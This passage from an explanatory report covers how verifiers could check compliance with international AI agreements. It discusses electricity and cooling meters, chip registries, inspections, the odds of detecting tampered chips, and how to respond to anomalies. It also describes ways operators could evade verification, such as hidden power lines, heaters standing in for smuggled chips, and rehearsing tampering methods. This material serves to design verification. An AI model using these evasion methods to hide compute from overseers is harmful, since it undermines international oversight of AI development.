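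**Electricity meters** are simpler. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data center. Measuring each chip precisely may mean redesigning the server to put a device between every chip and its power supply. Meters on each server's power supply are a compromise, and can show how many hours the chips were active. The verifier then compares this total with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

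chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Here, utilization means the share of the chip's peak computing rate that the work achieves. Suppose an operator declares 8 × 10²³ operations in a month on 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that work would take about 562,000 chip-hours. If the meters show that all 1,000 chips were active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, then 22% of that time is unexplained. An honest operator whose software reached only 31% utilization would produce the same figures. If the verifier assumes a low utilization, a cheating operator can run more efficiently than that and use the spare time for undeclared work, but if it assumes a high one, inefficient operators will look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest offering inefficient operators technical help to run their jobs more efficiently.

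The operator could bypass the meters with a hidden cable or an unmetered backup generator. **Cooling data** can help expose this, because the extra electricity also turns into heat. For water cooling,

heat removed (in kilowatts) ≈ 4.2 × water flow (liters per second) × temperature rise (°C)

A hidden 1-megawatt power supply would require about 24 more liters of cooling water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. Data centers already measure their cooling, so the main expense of checking for this is probably sensors that the operator can't adjust. The operator might still send the heat through a separate loop without sensors, though infrared images of the site might reveal where the heat comes out.

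Measurements of electricity and heat give almost the same information, because nearly all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat. If a smuggler removed all 32 chips from the rack described above, a 9.6 kW electric heater would keep the readings from both the power meter and the cooling sensors unchanged. The heater couldn't answer customers' prompts, so it would fail a check based on network traffic.

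**Delivery and repair records** show where each chip should be, so they can expose a "repair" that never happened or a chip that sends reports while it is supposedly at the manufacturer. Ansari thinks a registry that follows chips from factory to destruction is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023. The registry would be mostly paperwork, but checking it against network delays would need a few dozen servers in known places, which Ansari reports would cost under $1 million over several years. Dishonest buyers can forge documents or trade through shell companies, and chips already sold may have gaps in their history.

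Forging records takes accomplices, some of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini. They suggest protected, confidential meetings between employees and the verifier, but warn that a small, carefully vetted team might keep a violation secret.

**Inspections** need no new technology, but they take a lot of labor and can't be continuous. An inspector can confirm that the chip in a slot is the one in the reports, look for fresh solder, and search for unmetered cables. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities during construction to prevent anyone from adding a hidden room or pipe. An operator might bribe the inspectors, or delay them at the gate while staff put the chips back. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another, mainly to keep inspectors from stealing the operator's secrets.

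### A thousand tampered chips

For verification, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that would make it impossible to tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. The usual calculation suggests that even a weak seal could meet this requirement. If each of *n* tampered chips has an independent probability *p* of showing a trace, then

chance of at least one trace = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 1,000 chips and a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996%.

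This result assumes that each chip's chance of showing a trace is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the attacker uses the same method on every chip, and the method either always leaves a trace or never does. If there is a 1% chance that it does, the chance of any trace is 1% whether the attacker tampers with one chip or a thousand. For 1,000 chips, the expected number with a trace is ten, the same as with independent chances. But with independent chances a handful of chips will nearly always show a trace, while with one shared method usually none will and occasionally all 1,000 will.

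Real attacks fall between the two. The table assumes that the attacker divides 1,000 chips among several unrelated methods, each with a 1% chance of leaving a trace.

| Unrelated methods | Chance of at least one trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A software exploit that runs identically on every chip belongs near the top of the table. Opening packages by hand belongs nearer the bottom, because a technician can make a mistake on any one of them. A factory backdoor is the most fully shared method because, as Ansari points out, it spreads across an entire production run.

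Cankaya warns that attackers can also rehearse on spare chips and drop any method that leaves a trace. About 300 clean rehearsals would give an attacker 95% confidence that his method leaves a trace no more than 1% of the time. That isn't enough for an attack on 1,000 chips. If the chances are independent, keeping the overall risk below 5% requires a rate of about 0.005% per chip, and he would need roughly 58,000 clean rehearsals to be 95% confident of that. He could do this in about 40 days with a software attack that he can repeat once a minute on a single chip, but an attack that ruins a chip each time would destroy 58,000 chips.

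The verifier can make the chances of catching different chips independent by choosing at random which ones to inspect. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen chips a week in a fleet of 100,000, and the operator sends 1,000 chips to a laboratory for a week each. Each chip has a 1% chance of being selected during the week it is away, and careful work in the laboratory can't reduce that. The chance that inspectors catch at least one missing chip is about 99.996%. This requires inspecting about 125 eight-GPU servers a week, with too little notice for the operator to bring a chip back.

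Random sampling is much less likely to catch a small violation. If only ten of the 100,000 chips were away at the laboratory, the chance of catching at least one absence would be about 10%.

Tampering can go undetected even when it is almost certain to leave a trace. In a fleet of this size, ten genuine traces could arrive alongside a hundred false alarms, as in the earlier example of unexplained restarts, so the verifier needs a low-effort way to tell them apart.

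### What should follow an anomaly

The easiest response is to send a new nonce at once and ask for the complete signed report, rather than the output of the operator's own checking software, which he could have edited. This takes seconds and resolves lost messages and temporary errors. The verifier should keep the first report even if the second is clean, since the operator may have restored the genuine firmware in between. The verifier also shouldn't tell him which value looked odd.

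If a fresh challenge doesn't settle the matter, the verifier can compare the chip with others of the same model that run the same firmware in the same kind of server. An anomaly that appears at many unrelated companies is probably a bug. The comparison has to include other operators' chips, because if one operator has altered all of its chips in the same way, each will look normal next to the others, and an unaltered replacement will look anomalous.

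An anomaly that remains unexplained after both steps justifies an unannounced inspection. Before anyone moves the chip, the inspector should connect the verifier's own equipment to it and compare its identity and stored counts with the reports received remotely. If the chip has signed 1,043 reports but the verifier has received number 1,300, something other than that chip has been signing reports. The inspector can then examine the board, read the meters and take the chip away for testing. Including a few randomly chosen chips in every visit would make it harder for the operator to work out what prompted the inspection.

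The parties also have to decide whether a suspect chip can keep working in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to power off AI hardware whenever existing methods can't give enough assurance about its use. Inspectors or approved devices would then confirm that it stayed off. Applying this rule to a single chip would remove the operator's reason to prolong the dispute. It would be harsh on honest operators with faulty chips, so lending them spare chips or compensating them for false alarms might make the rule easier to accept.

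An operator could also refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an agreement on AI could make refusal a violation. The verifier then wouldn't have to prove what happened to the chip before acting.
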